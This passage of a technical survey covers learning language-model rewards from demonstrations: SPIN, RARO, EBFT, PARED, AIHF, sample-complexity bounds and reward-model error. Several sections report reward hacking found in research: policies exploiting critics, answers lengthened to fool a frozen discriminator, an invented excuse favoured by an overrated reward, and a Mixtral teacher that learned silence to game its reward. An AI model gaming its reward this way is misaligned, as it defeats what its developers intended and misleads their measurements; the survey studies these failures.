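Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been trained with SFT on 200,000 dialogues. They call the demonstrations human, but OpenAI models wrote the dialogues. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 of the prompts raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The gain was 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and close to zero by the fourth. Further passes of SFT added less than a point.

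Li, Zhang and colleagues found much less benefit over SFT. They also tested their own variant, SPIF, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. This loss pulls β log(π/π_t) towards 0.5 on demonstrations and −0.5 on the model's answers. Like LS-IQ, SPIF minimises a χ² divergence to an equal mixture of demonstrations and model answers, and it keeps the ideal reward bounded. The table gives averages over four benchmarks after three rounds.

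| Model | Before | SFT | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIF's gains levelled off after the third of six rounds. Both groups of researchers expect such a limit, because training a model to match a fixed set of demonstrations cannot improve it beyond them.

### A critic that compares answers

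SPIN's reward is a ratio of probabilities, which is hard to calculate for a model that reasons before it answers. The demonstrations contain only final answers, and the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum by training a critic. Its method, RARO, rewards the critic for identifying the demonstration and rewards the policy when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the demonstration.

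The min-max IRL update, applied to final answers, provably follows the gradient of the demonstrations' likelihood if the policy is always soft-optimal for the current reward. A critic can also learn the reward by labelling single answers as demonstrations or model outputs, scoring 1 for each correct label. With equal numbers of each, its best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so training against this critic is the same game as linear SPIN with bounded rewards.

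The experiments use a different method from the one in the proofs. Their critic compares a demonstration with a model answer and can output a tie, and one network serves as both critic and policy. Cai and colleagues leave a bound on the number of demonstrations to future work.

RARO was tested on maths problems, poetry and Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. Comparing it with training that uses a verifier, a program that checks answers, shows what learning from demonstrations alone failed to achieve.

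| Task and model | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Maths accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

A perfect imitator's poems would win against the expert's about half the time. RARO moved closer to that rate but remained well below it. The critic's and policy's rewards oscillated during poetry training.

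The policy could also exploit the critic by cycling through a fixed set of tricks. Cai and colleagues countered this by drawing half the critic's examples from all earlier rounds. Without those examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

### Rewards that depend on a few features

A critic that takes whole answers as input can detect any difference from the demonstrations, including irrelevant ones. A developer can instead calculate a few features of each answer and make the reward depend only on those. Answers with the same feature values then earn the same reward, as the formal and casual apologies did, so training on this reward can at best make the model match the demonstrations on those features.

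The form of the reward can weaken the guarantee further. Suppose length is the only feature, and the demonstrator writes 100 words half the time and 500 words otherwise. A reward that is linear in length can distinguish a model from the demonstrator only if their average lengths differ, so it can't distinguish one that always writes 300 words. Adding a squared-length term fixes this case. But the new reward still can't distinguish a model that writes 50 words 32% of the time, 300 words 36% of the time and 550 words 32% of the time, because its average length and average squared length match the demonstrator's, even though it never writes an answer of 100 or 500 words.

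Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), from Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, uses a very large set of features: the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, taken at three depths. For each prompt, it minimises the squared distance between the average features of the model's answers and those of the demonstrations. It needs no critic, because the reward for an answer follows from this distance:

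r(y′) = 2φ(y′) · φ(y) − 2φ(y′) · (the model's average features),

where φ(y) is the list of features of the demonstration. An answer earns more for resembling the demonstration and less for resembling the model's other answers.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, each with its own feature, and the demonstrator gives A 70% of the time. If the model gives A with probability q, the average reward is 2(0.7 − q) for A and 2(q − 0.7) for B, so both are zero when q is 0.7. A fixed reward can't single out this policy, but EBFT's reward changes with the model's behaviour.

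Jelassi and colleagues show that EBFT recovers the demonstrator's distribution if the features are rich enough that equal feature averages imply equal distributions. They suggest that their features come close. In general the condition can't hold exactly, because each feature gives only one equation and there are far more possible answers than features. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible answers of eight tokens, the length EBFT samples in training.

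### PARED: eight features and a refitted discriminator

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe each answer with only eight features. Another language model scores the answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, a topic model gives the shares of five topics, and the last feature is length. Their method, PARED, fits a logistic discriminator to these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. During training, PARED refits the discriminator on a mixture of the original data and recent answers.

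Wiliński and colleagues prove that the discriminator can do no better than chance if and only if the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same averages for all these terms. These averages cover all prompts for a given audience, whereas EBFT compares averages for each prompt separately. A model could therefore match the demonstrations' average length while writing long answers to prompts where the demonstrator wrote short ones.

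The KL penalty also shifts the result. If the model matched every average, the discriminator would give each answer a probability of 1/2 and the reward would be constant. Policies would then differ only in their penalty, which is lowest for the reference model.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, so the method imitated another model, despite the paper's title. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Another language model judged each trained model's answers against the original model's, and the table shows win rates with ties excluded.

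| Training method | Without SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, with demonstrations as winners | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reward for helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED alone did worse than SFT, but it improved a model already trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. Without SFT, PARED did no better than rewarding only the two quality scores, so the demonstrations added no measurable benefit in that case. The DPO baseline resembles a first round of SPIN, except that its losing answers came from a saved set. Without SFT, the DPO-trained model performed about as well as the original model.

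With only 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons, PARED won 64.6%, and PARED after SFT won 65.5%. Results also varied with the model. On Gemma 3-4B with 4,000 demonstrations, PARED after SFT won 61.8%, compared with 75.9% for rewarding the quality scores after SFT.

The researchers also used the reward to choose among finished answers. They fitted discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, then picked the highest-scoring of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers to each prompt. The chosen answer beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time.

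This gain is modest given how well the discriminators separated demonstrations from model answers. A randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the discriminators may do this largely by recognising which model wrote an answer, which doesn't help them rank answers from the same model. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, with and without the demonstration instructions, the figure for both audiences together fell from about 87% to 68%. Wiliński and colleagues suggest another reason for the modest gain, that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much.

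### Exploiting answer length

The discriminator scored longer answers higher, partly because length helped distinguish the demonstrations from the model's initial answers. To test whether training would raise the score by lengthening answers, Wiliński and colleagues ran PARED after SFT with the discriminator either frozen or refitted.

| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the start, in tokens | 574 | 553 |
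| Average length at the end, in tokens | 1,480 | 648 |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores a model answer | 8% | 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. With the discriminator frozen, the model's answers grew to almost three times that length and scored as more typical of the demonstrator than the demonstrations did. Refitting the discriminator largely removed the incentive to write long answers, because very long answers now came mainly from the model.

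Refitting made little difference when the researchers left length out of the features, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen reward and 84.6% for the refitted one. Length also did not grow out of control when training started without SFT. The experiment therefore shows that refitting can correct one particular exploit, but it does not show that a frozen reward always fails.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduce VARL, which combines a discriminator with a verifier. As Wiliński and colleagues describe it, the discriminator's score gates the reward for answers that pass the verifier, so the demonstrations influence how the model reaches a correct answer. Length was a problem here too, because discriminators that read whole stories exploited it and made training unstable. Training was more stable with summarised features. Because the verifier also shapes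 the reward, VARL's target differs from the demonstrator's distribution whenever the demonstrator makes mistakes that the verifier would reject.

### Adding human comparisons

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to demonstrations and human comparisons together. Their method, AIHF, chooses the reward r that maximises

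w · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π_r) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons under r),

where π_r is the soft-optimal policy for r and w sets the weight of the demonstrations. The demonstration term raises the reward of demonstrated answers and lowers that of the policy's own answers, as in RARO. If w is zero, reward learning no longer depends on the policy, which, as Zeng and colleagues also note, leaves the usual reward-learning and reinforcement learning steps of RLHF.

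Suppose 70 of 100 demonstrations give answer A and the rest give B, and people prefer A in 7 of 10 comparisons. Both sources imply odds of 7 to 3 for A, and joint fitting with equal weight per observation gives A 70% of the time. Standard RLHF first learns these odds from SFT. Optimising the reward learned from the comparisons, with β = 1, then multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the model gives A 84% of the time.

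If people instead preferred A in 9 of the 10 comparisons, the model would produce A 72% of the time under joint fitting and 95% under RLHF. Joint fitting therefore reproduces the demonstrated behaviour only when the comparisons agree with the demonstrations or are given little weight.

The convergence theorem covers an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. After K updates, the average squared gradient is at most proportional to 1/√K, and the policy approaches the soft-optimal one for the current reward at the same rate. The gradient can be zero at a reward that isn't the best one, so the theorem doesn't establish that the trained policy matches the demonstrator.

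In experiments with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, AIHF scored higher than RLHF on a separate reward model. The 1-billion-parameter AIHF model also stayed closer to the SFT model, which is indirect evidence of closer imitation because the SFT model was trained on the same demonstrations.

### Better scores without closer imitation

Most of these experiments measured whether answers were correct or whether a judge preferred them. A model can improve on both measures while moving away from the demonstrations, as happened with PARED. Wiliński and colleagues tracked the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions, on the eight features. Without SFT, PARED reduced this distance from 0.065 to 0.020 on Qwen. After SFT, it rose from 0.0075 to 0.024 while the win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8%. The distance also rose in the other two experiments that started from SFT.

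Removing length from the reward gave a similar result. Without SFT, PARED won 84.6% of comparisons with length removed and 72.1% with it included. The figures come from separate rounds of judging, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but using more information about the demonstrations evidently didn't ensure a better score.

Held-out cross-entropy is a more direct test of imitation. It is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to demonstrations it hasn't trained on, and it equals the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model plus a constant. Jelassi and colleagues measured it alongside accuracy on coding and translation. EBFT, which they trained with an added cross-entropy term, was more accurate than SFT and about as accurate as reinforcement learning with a verifier, and it had lower cross-entropy than either. Reinforcement learning with a verifier also raised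 accuracy, but on the coding questions it raised the model's cross-entropy above its level before training.

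## How many demonstrations the guarantees need

Many of the results so far assume unlimited demonstrations or treat the expert's distribution as known. A developer with a finite dataset needs to know how fast the error shrinks as the dataset grows, and whether long tasks need more demonstrations than short ones.

### Compounding errors

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors compound in behavioural cloning, so the bound on its loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

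Suppose a run has T steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the expert with probability ε in each state the expert visits. The chance that it departs at least once during a run is at most εT. After departing, the clone may reach states that no demonstration covers, and it can lose up to T in total reward. The expected loss is therefore at most εT².

In a 100-step drive, a car earns 1 for each step on the road, and the clone driving it drifts into the ditch with probability 0.001 per step and stays there. The bound on the loss is 0.001 × 100² = 10. The actual loss is 4.9, the sum over all steps of the probability that the car has already drifted. It is about half the bound because a late mistake loses fewer steps of reward than an early one. On a 200-step drive the loss is 18.8, nearly four times as large. If the car could get back on the road after one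 lost step, the losses would be about 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell proposed algorithms that train over several episodes of interaction instead. In later methods of this kind, the expert also labels the states the learner reaches by mistake. These labels can teach the learner how to recover, and the bound on its mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T.

### Measuring the error over whole runs

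The εT² bound holds ε fixed as T grows, but longer demonstrations also contain more actions to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra took this into account in 2024, in an analysis that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises and builds on. They measured the error by the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution over whole runs, P, and the clone's, Q:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))²,

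where the sum covers every possible run z. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never produce the same run. The total variation distance is at most D.

Suppose the developer picks the policy with the highest likelihood from a finite class Π that contains the expert's policy. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* gives a version of the bound with explicit constants for single responses, which can be whole sequences of tokens. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ,

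D² ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.0105.

The bound on D² doesn't depend on the number of steps. In the car example, the clone completes the 100-step drive with probability 0.905, so D² is 0.098, close to εT = 0.1. Bounding D² therefore roughly bounds εT. If the drive doubles in length while the class and the number of demonstrations stay the same, the guaranteed ε halves, so the bound on the loss, εT², only doubles.

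The remaining growth comes from the total reward available, which increases by 1 with each step. If the total reward is at most 1 however long the run is, as when a response gets a single score, the bound on the loss doesn't grow with length, provided the policy class doesn't grow with T either. The class stays the same size if the policy applies one rule at every step, but log|Π| grows in proportion to T if the policy can use a different rule at each step.

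For language models, the bound is better at describing how error scales than at predicting how many demonstrations a developer needs. A model with a billion 32-bit parameters gives log|Π| of about 22 billion, so guaranteeing a D² below 0.1 would take more than a trillion demonstrations. Pretraining presumably narrows the range of policies that SFT is likely to find, but the bound doesn't account for that.

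### From distance to lost reward

How much reward the clone loses depends on whether the expert's random choices affect the return. If every answer is either correct or wrong and the expert is always correct, a wrong answer has P(z) = 0 and contributes its full probability Q(z) to D². The clone's chance of answering wrongly is therefore at most D², which falls as 1/n.

If some of the demonstrator's choices are better than others, the loss can fall more slowly. For total rewards between 0 and B, the bound of Foster and colleagues is, up to constants and logarithms,

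√(V·D²) + B·D².

Here V is the expected squared difference between the value of the expert's action and the value of the state, summed over the steps of a run. It is zero if the expert's choices never affect the expected return, and it can't exceed B²/4, however long the run is.

If only answer A is correct, and the demonstrator gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, a clone trained on 100 demonstrations typically misestimates A's share by about 0.046, and its reward is off by the same amount. For the same clone, D² is only about 0.0025. This squared distance falls as 1/n, while the error in reward falls as 1/√n. Under Ciosek's sample bound for the 0/1 reward, the total variation distance also falls as 1/√n. If both answers are correct, the same error in A's share does not affect the reward.

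### Faster rates for inverse reinforcement learning

Until recently, the proven rates for IRL were worse than those for cloning, even though IRL can use the environment and cloning can't. The usual measure for IRL is the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over runs to the learner's, which is always at least D². The IRL loss is proportional to the *excess* KL divergence, which is the part above the smallest value that any reward in the class can achieve. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that earlier bounds on this loss grew with the square of the horizon and fell as 1/√n, so cutting such a bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

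They prove a rate of 1/n, which needs only ten times as many. The reward must be a weighted sum of d features, with bounded weights and an entropy bonus of strength β, and every change in the weights must change the soft-optimal policy. Once n is large enough, the excess KL divergence is at most of order

d⋆ log(1/δ)/(βn),

plus a term that falls as 1/n². The effective dimension d⋆ compares how much feature totals vary between demonstrations with how strongly the policy responds to the weights.

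The IRL loss depends on the demonstrations only through their average feature totals, which are off by about 1/√n when there are n demonstrations. The entropy bonus makes the loss curved around its minimum, so this error moves the fitted weights by only about 1/√n. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so the excess loss is about 1/n. Most of the proof shows that the curvature doesn't change too abruptly near the minimum.

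If transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, d⋆ equals βd and the rate is d/n. Cloning has the same rate when the log-probabilities of actions are linear in d features, up to a normalising term. The matching rates are consistent with the equivalence between min-max IRL and maximum likelihood.

Random transitions increase d⋆ because chance adds noise to the feature totals. In the example with one feature and β = 1, the expert chose equally often between a safe lane and a bridge that reached the main road half the time. Whether a drive reaches the main road has a variance of 0.1875, of which only 0.0625 comes from the expert's choices. The effective dimension is therefore 3 instead of 1, so min-max IRL needs about three times as many recordings as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy.

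The minimum n is also larger when β is small or when some feature barely affects behaviour. With random transitions, it can grow with T². A second version of the theorem holds for every n but has larger constants.

Neither version requires the expert to be soft-optimal for a reward in the class. When the expert isn't, the corresponding bound for maximum likelihood over the same rewards includes the largest log-ratio of the expert's probability for a run to the closest available policy's probability for that run. This log-ratio can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite.

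There is also a lower bound on the error in the reward weights, with each error counted by how much it affects the loss. For any estimation method and any chosen reward, given enough demonstrations, some expert reward near the chosen one makes the squared error at least cβd/n with probability at least one half. With deterministic transitions and an expert that fits the class, this matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no method can achieve a faster rate than 1/n. The constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the lower bound hardly constrains the actual number of demonstrations needed.

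### When interaction gives IRL an advantage

A developer may care only about the return under an unknown test reward. If that reward belongs to the reward class, IRL doesn't have to match the expert's distribution over runs. The learner only has to get about the same return as the expert under every reward in the class. It can check this by acting in the environment, where its returns reflect its mistakes.

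Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in return by

βΔ_H + 2Δ_n,

where Δ_H is the range of possible entropies and Δ_n is the largest error in estimating the expert's return from the demonstrations, over all rewards in the class. For linear rewards Δ_n falls as 1/√n. The entropy term can be large. With 100 choices between two actions, Δ_H is 69, so β = 0.1 allows a loss of 6.9. The developer therefore has to shrink β as the dataset grows, or set it to zero.

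IRL's advantage is therefore clearest in tasks where small errors grow. Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that, in the worst case, a broad class of methods that learn without access to the environment, including cloning, has errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. The IRL bound does not grow this way as long as the test reward is in the reward class and the demonstrations give an accurate estimate of the expert's returns.

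### Cloning first, then reinforcement learning

A developer who can observe rewards may use demonstrations to reduce the reinforcement learning needed. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a method that clones the expert and then maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the clone, which serves as the reference policy.

Suppose there are S states, A actions, T steps and n demonstrations. The clone's probability for an action in a given state and step is the number of times the expert took that action there plus 1, divided by the number of times the expert visited that state at that step plus A. For example, if there are three actions and the expert took the same one on all eight visits, the clone gives that action a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Adding 1 keeps the KL divergence finite. Over whole runs, the KL divergence from the expert to the clone, K, is at most of order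 SAT/n up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound in the paper matches this. The bound grows with T because the clone learns a separate table for each step.

The guarantee for the trained policy follows from treating the expert as one candidate in the penalised problem. The expert's score there is its return minus βK. The best policy scores at least as well, and training finds one within η of the best. Since the penalty can only lower a score, the trained policy's true return is at least

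(the expert's return) − βK − η.

If K is 0.5, a penalty of β = 0.1 costs at most 0.05. Doubling the demonstrations halves the bound on K, so β can double at the same cost. A stronger penalty makes the remaining problem easier to learn: the number of practice episodes needed to get within ε of the best score is at most of order T⁵S²A/(βε). With the largest β that the cloning bound allows, this becomes

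T⁶S³A²/(nε²).

Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the bound on further interaction. The result is informative mainly about this relationship, because the numerator is about a trillion even with only 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps.

The guarantee is that the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible, assuming the expert's is within ε/2. The policy may reach that return by acting differently from the expert.

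### The extension to RLHF

The same paper extends the method to human comparisons. It follows a simplified version of the usual RLHF steps, in which the clone generates both runs in each comparison and serves as the reference policy. The bound on further interaction stays the same under these assumptions:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, or its rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In the linear case, the expert's policy must also have a log-linear form.
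- The probability of preferring one run depends on the difference in total reward through a known increasing function, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- The expert is within ε/15 of optimal.
- In the finite case, there are at least of order T²SA/ε demonstrations and ζSA/ε comparisons, up to logarithms.

The factor ζ is large when the preference function becomes nearly flat. If one run is far better than another, people almost always choose the better one, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ζ is about 5 if total rewards differ by at most 1 and about 22,000 if they can differ by as much as 10.

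With at least the minimum number of demonstrations, the penalty can be strong enough to keep the trained policy close to the clone. The fitted reward then only has to be accurate for runs similar to the ones people compared. Earlier methods for fixed datasets instead lowered the estimated reward wherever the estimate was uncertain.

Comparisons improve the guarantee when the expert is stochastic and somewhat suboptimal. With the minimum number of demonstrations, cloning alone then guarantees a loss of order √ε, while the full method guarantees order ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. If the expert is deterministic, cloning alone already guarantees order ε, and the reward model does not improve the bound.

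### When one correct answer is enough

All the cloning bounds depend on the size or complexity of a policy class that contains the demonstrator, at least approximately. But a maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and there may be no small class that describes how a demonstrator chooses among them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* drops the assumption about the demonstrator's policy and instead assumes that the true reward, which defines the correct answers, belongs to a known finite class R.

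Maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption. Suppose there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. The first is the true reward, so every demonstration is 0. The natural policy class contains every policy whose answers are all accepted by the same reward. It therefore includes a policy that answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 on all others, because the second reward accepts both answers. Maximum likelihood can select this policy, since no other policy gives the demonstrations a higher likelihood. If almost all future prompts are new, the selected policy is almost always wrong.

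The theorem shows that *some* maximiser of the likelihood fails. Others output 0 everywhere, and training a neural network might well find one of those, but their likelihood is no higher than that of the maximiser that fails.

A smaller policy class can cause a different failure. Suppose the developer includes one policy for each reward, and each policy picks uniformly among the answers its reward accepts. On one prompt, the true reward accepts 101 answers and a rival accepts 100, with only one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives that answer, the rival's policy assigns it probability 1/100 and the true reward's policy assigns it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival's policy, which is correct 1% of the time, however many demonstrations there are.

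The paper's own learner keeps a weight for every reward in R, starting at 1. For each prompt, it gives the answer whose accepting rewards have the largest total weight. It then sees the demonstration, without learning whether its own answer was correct, and updates the weights:

1. A reward that rejects the demonstration drops to zero.
2. A reward that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles.
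3. A reward that accepts both stays the same.

The total weight never rises. The rewards that accept the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept the demonstration, so step 1 removes at least as much weight as step 2 adds. The true reward always accepts the demonstration, so its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, regardless of how many answers are possible or how the demonstrator chooses among the correct ones.

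To answer new prompts, a developer runs a slightly softer version once through n demonstrations and picks one of the n intermediate policies at random for each prompt. If the demonstrator is always optimal, the expected loss is at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/n.

For a million rewards and δ = 0.05, about 5,300 demonstrations guarantee a loss below 5%. If the demonstrator falls short of optimal by Δ on average, the bound grows by a term of order √(Δ log|R|/n).

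This learner isn't designed to reproduce the demonstrator's choices. It also can't run as written on rewards computed by neural networks, because it needs a separate weight for every possible setting of the parameters. Whether a practical approximation could replace SFT remains open.

The table collects the main rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the number of demonstrations, n.

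| Result | Main assumptions | What is recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, cloning | Error ε per step in the expert's states | Return | Loss up to εT² |
| Foster, Block and Misra, cloning | Policy class Π contains the expert | Distribution over runs | D² falls as log\|Π\|/n |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, IRL | Linear reward with d features, entropy bonus | Closest distribution over runs in the class | Excess KL falls as d⋆/(βn), or d/n if transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the class |
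| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, IRL for return | Test reward in the linear class, access to the environment | Return | Loss falls as 1/√n if β shrinks too |
| *Demonstration-Regularized RL* | Finite problem, near-optimal expert, observed rewards | Near-optimal return | Further episodes: T⁶S³A²/(nε²) |
| *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, with comparisons | As above, with enough demonstrations and comparisons in place of observed rewards | Near-optimal return | The same |
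| *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* | Reward class R contains the true reward, optimal demonstrator | Return | Loss falls as log\|R\|/n |

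## When the reward is wrong outside the demonstrations

A bonus raises the reward of demonstrated answers, but the rewards of other answers come from a reward model fitted to limited data. If that model gives too high a reward to an answer nobody demonstrated, a bonus that would be large enough under the true reward may be too small.

### One overrated answer, or many

In the earlier example of the student who asks how to reply about a late assignment, suppose human raters would score the apology 1, the brush-off 2 and an invented hospital visit 0. A bonus of 2 raises the apology to 3, the highest of the three. But the reward model's training data contained nothing like the hospital story, and the model scores it 3.5 instead of 0. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always produces the hospital story.

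A KL penalty helps only if it is strong, but a strong penalty also weakens the effect of the bonus. Suppose the reference policy gives the apology 19% of the time, the brush-off 80% and the hospital story 1%. With β = 0.1 and correct scores, the apology's probability would be above 99.9%. Overestimating the hospital story's score reduces the apology's probability to 11% and raises the hospital story's to 89%. With β = 1 and the same overestimate, the hospital story's probability is only 3%, but the brush-off's is 59%.

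The penalty also allows many overrated answers, taken together, to be as likely as a demonstration that scores higher than any of them. At β = 0.1, a demonstration with a reference probability of 0.001 needed a bonus of about 0.99 to reach 95%. If the reward model also overrates 50 other answers by 0.6, and each has the same reference probability of 0.001, then each is about 50 times less likely than the demonstration. Together they are about as likely as the demonstration, whose probability falls to 49%. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would still always give the demonstration.

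Long demonstrations are more vulnerable to reward errors, because most of their bonus only offsets a low starting probability. Suppose the 200-token demonstration gets its bonus of 10.3, and some group of other answers makes up 1% of the reference policy's output. If the reward model overrates that group by just 0.76, the group becomes as likely as the demonstration.

### Low average error and high loss

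Developers usually test a reward model on data similar to its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error on such a test guarantees a low loss in true return for a policy trained on the reward. But for any fixed error, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with a high loss.

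For single responses, a short argument shows why both results hold. Let ε be the average absolute error on the test data, and d the smallest probability of any response in those data. The errors on any two responses can't add up to more than ε/d, or the average would exceed ε. So the reward model's top-ranked response has a true reward at most ε/d below the best. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 this way requires ε to be below 0.1d. With 10⁴⁰ possible answers of eight tokens, d is at most 10⁻⁴⁰, and no realistic test could establish such a low error. If the hospital story makes up one in a million test answers, overrating it by 3.5 adds only 0.0000035 to the average error.

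Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under the kind of regularisation used in RLHF. Suppose the test data come from the reference policy and one in a million of its answers is bad. With β = 0.1, by the log-odds formula, overrating the bad answers by about 1.7 raises their probability to 95% but adds only 0.0000017 to the average error. If the bad answers were rarer, the required overestimate would grow only logarithmically, so its effect on the average error would shrink.

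The penalty limits the effect of reward errors when the learned reward is bounded. If the reward lies between 0 and R, the optimal policy gives no response more than e^(R/β) times its reference probability. The reward's average error on the optimal policy's responses is therefore at most e^(R/β) times its average error on the reference policy's responses. This factor is about 2.7 if β equals R, but about 22,000 if β is a tenth of R.

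Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes that this bound fails when transitions are random, as when a user supplies part of a conversation. In that case, an event with probability p under the optimal policy is only guaranteed to have a probability of at least a constant times a power of p in the reference data. The exponent is above 1 and grows as β falls, so the data may contain very few examples of behaviour that the trained policy shows only occasionally.

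The training prompts also need good coverage. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse how well a policy trained on n prompts does on new ones. They assume that training uses the true reward, which is linear in known features. Their main condition, feature coverage, requires the part of any response's features outside the span of the training prompts' features to shrink as n grows. The loss from having finitely many prompts is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient ascent for T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/8), so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

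The theorem assumes that the features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more responses than features. It also does not protect against a wrong reward. If a developer trained on a flawed linear reward, the same analysis would imply that the policy pursues that reward on new prompts too.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers hope that a KL penalty will preserve the starting model's good behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can be relied on to do this when the reference policy is a trusted demonstrator, but not when it is only an imitation of one.

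Imitation training makes the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator small, but this divergence barely penalises the imitator for actions the demonstrator never takes. Assigning 1% probability to such an action adds only 0.01 to the divergence. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability to 50%, and the resulting policy has a KL divergence of 1.6 from the imitator but an infinite one from the demonstrator.

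Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computable models and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. Given a simple event that has never happened, every model that fits the demonstrations has a counterpart that behaves identically until the event and then seeks high reward. The two have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot separate them. The counterpart has less weight only because its program is longer, by Δ bits that mostly describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy.

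The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to reward-seeking after the event, and a trained policy can switch to it with a total KL of about Δ bits. If Δ is 30, this is 21 in the natural-log units used so far. With β = 0.1, the total penalty is 2.1, however long the policy then collects reward. More demonstrations help very little. They rule out the simplest unprecedented events, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

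The argument assumes that achieving near-maximal reward is harmful, that the agent is capable enough to find a way to do it, and that the imitator resembles Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. Cohen and colleagues concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but see it as the limit of careful and open-minded prediction.

They also tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The trained model played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a simulated student's replies were. Each conversation of 256 tokens had a total KL budget of 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used most of the budget early on, and staying silent after that added little KL divergence. Another language model judged the untrained teacher better in 89% of comparisons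 with the budget-20 version and 85% with the budget-10 version.

A budget of 10 would let a policy always do something that the reference model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are silent even that often, so the policy was probably further from the human data than from the model. This is a judgement, because they couldn't measure the human rate. The experiment also doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

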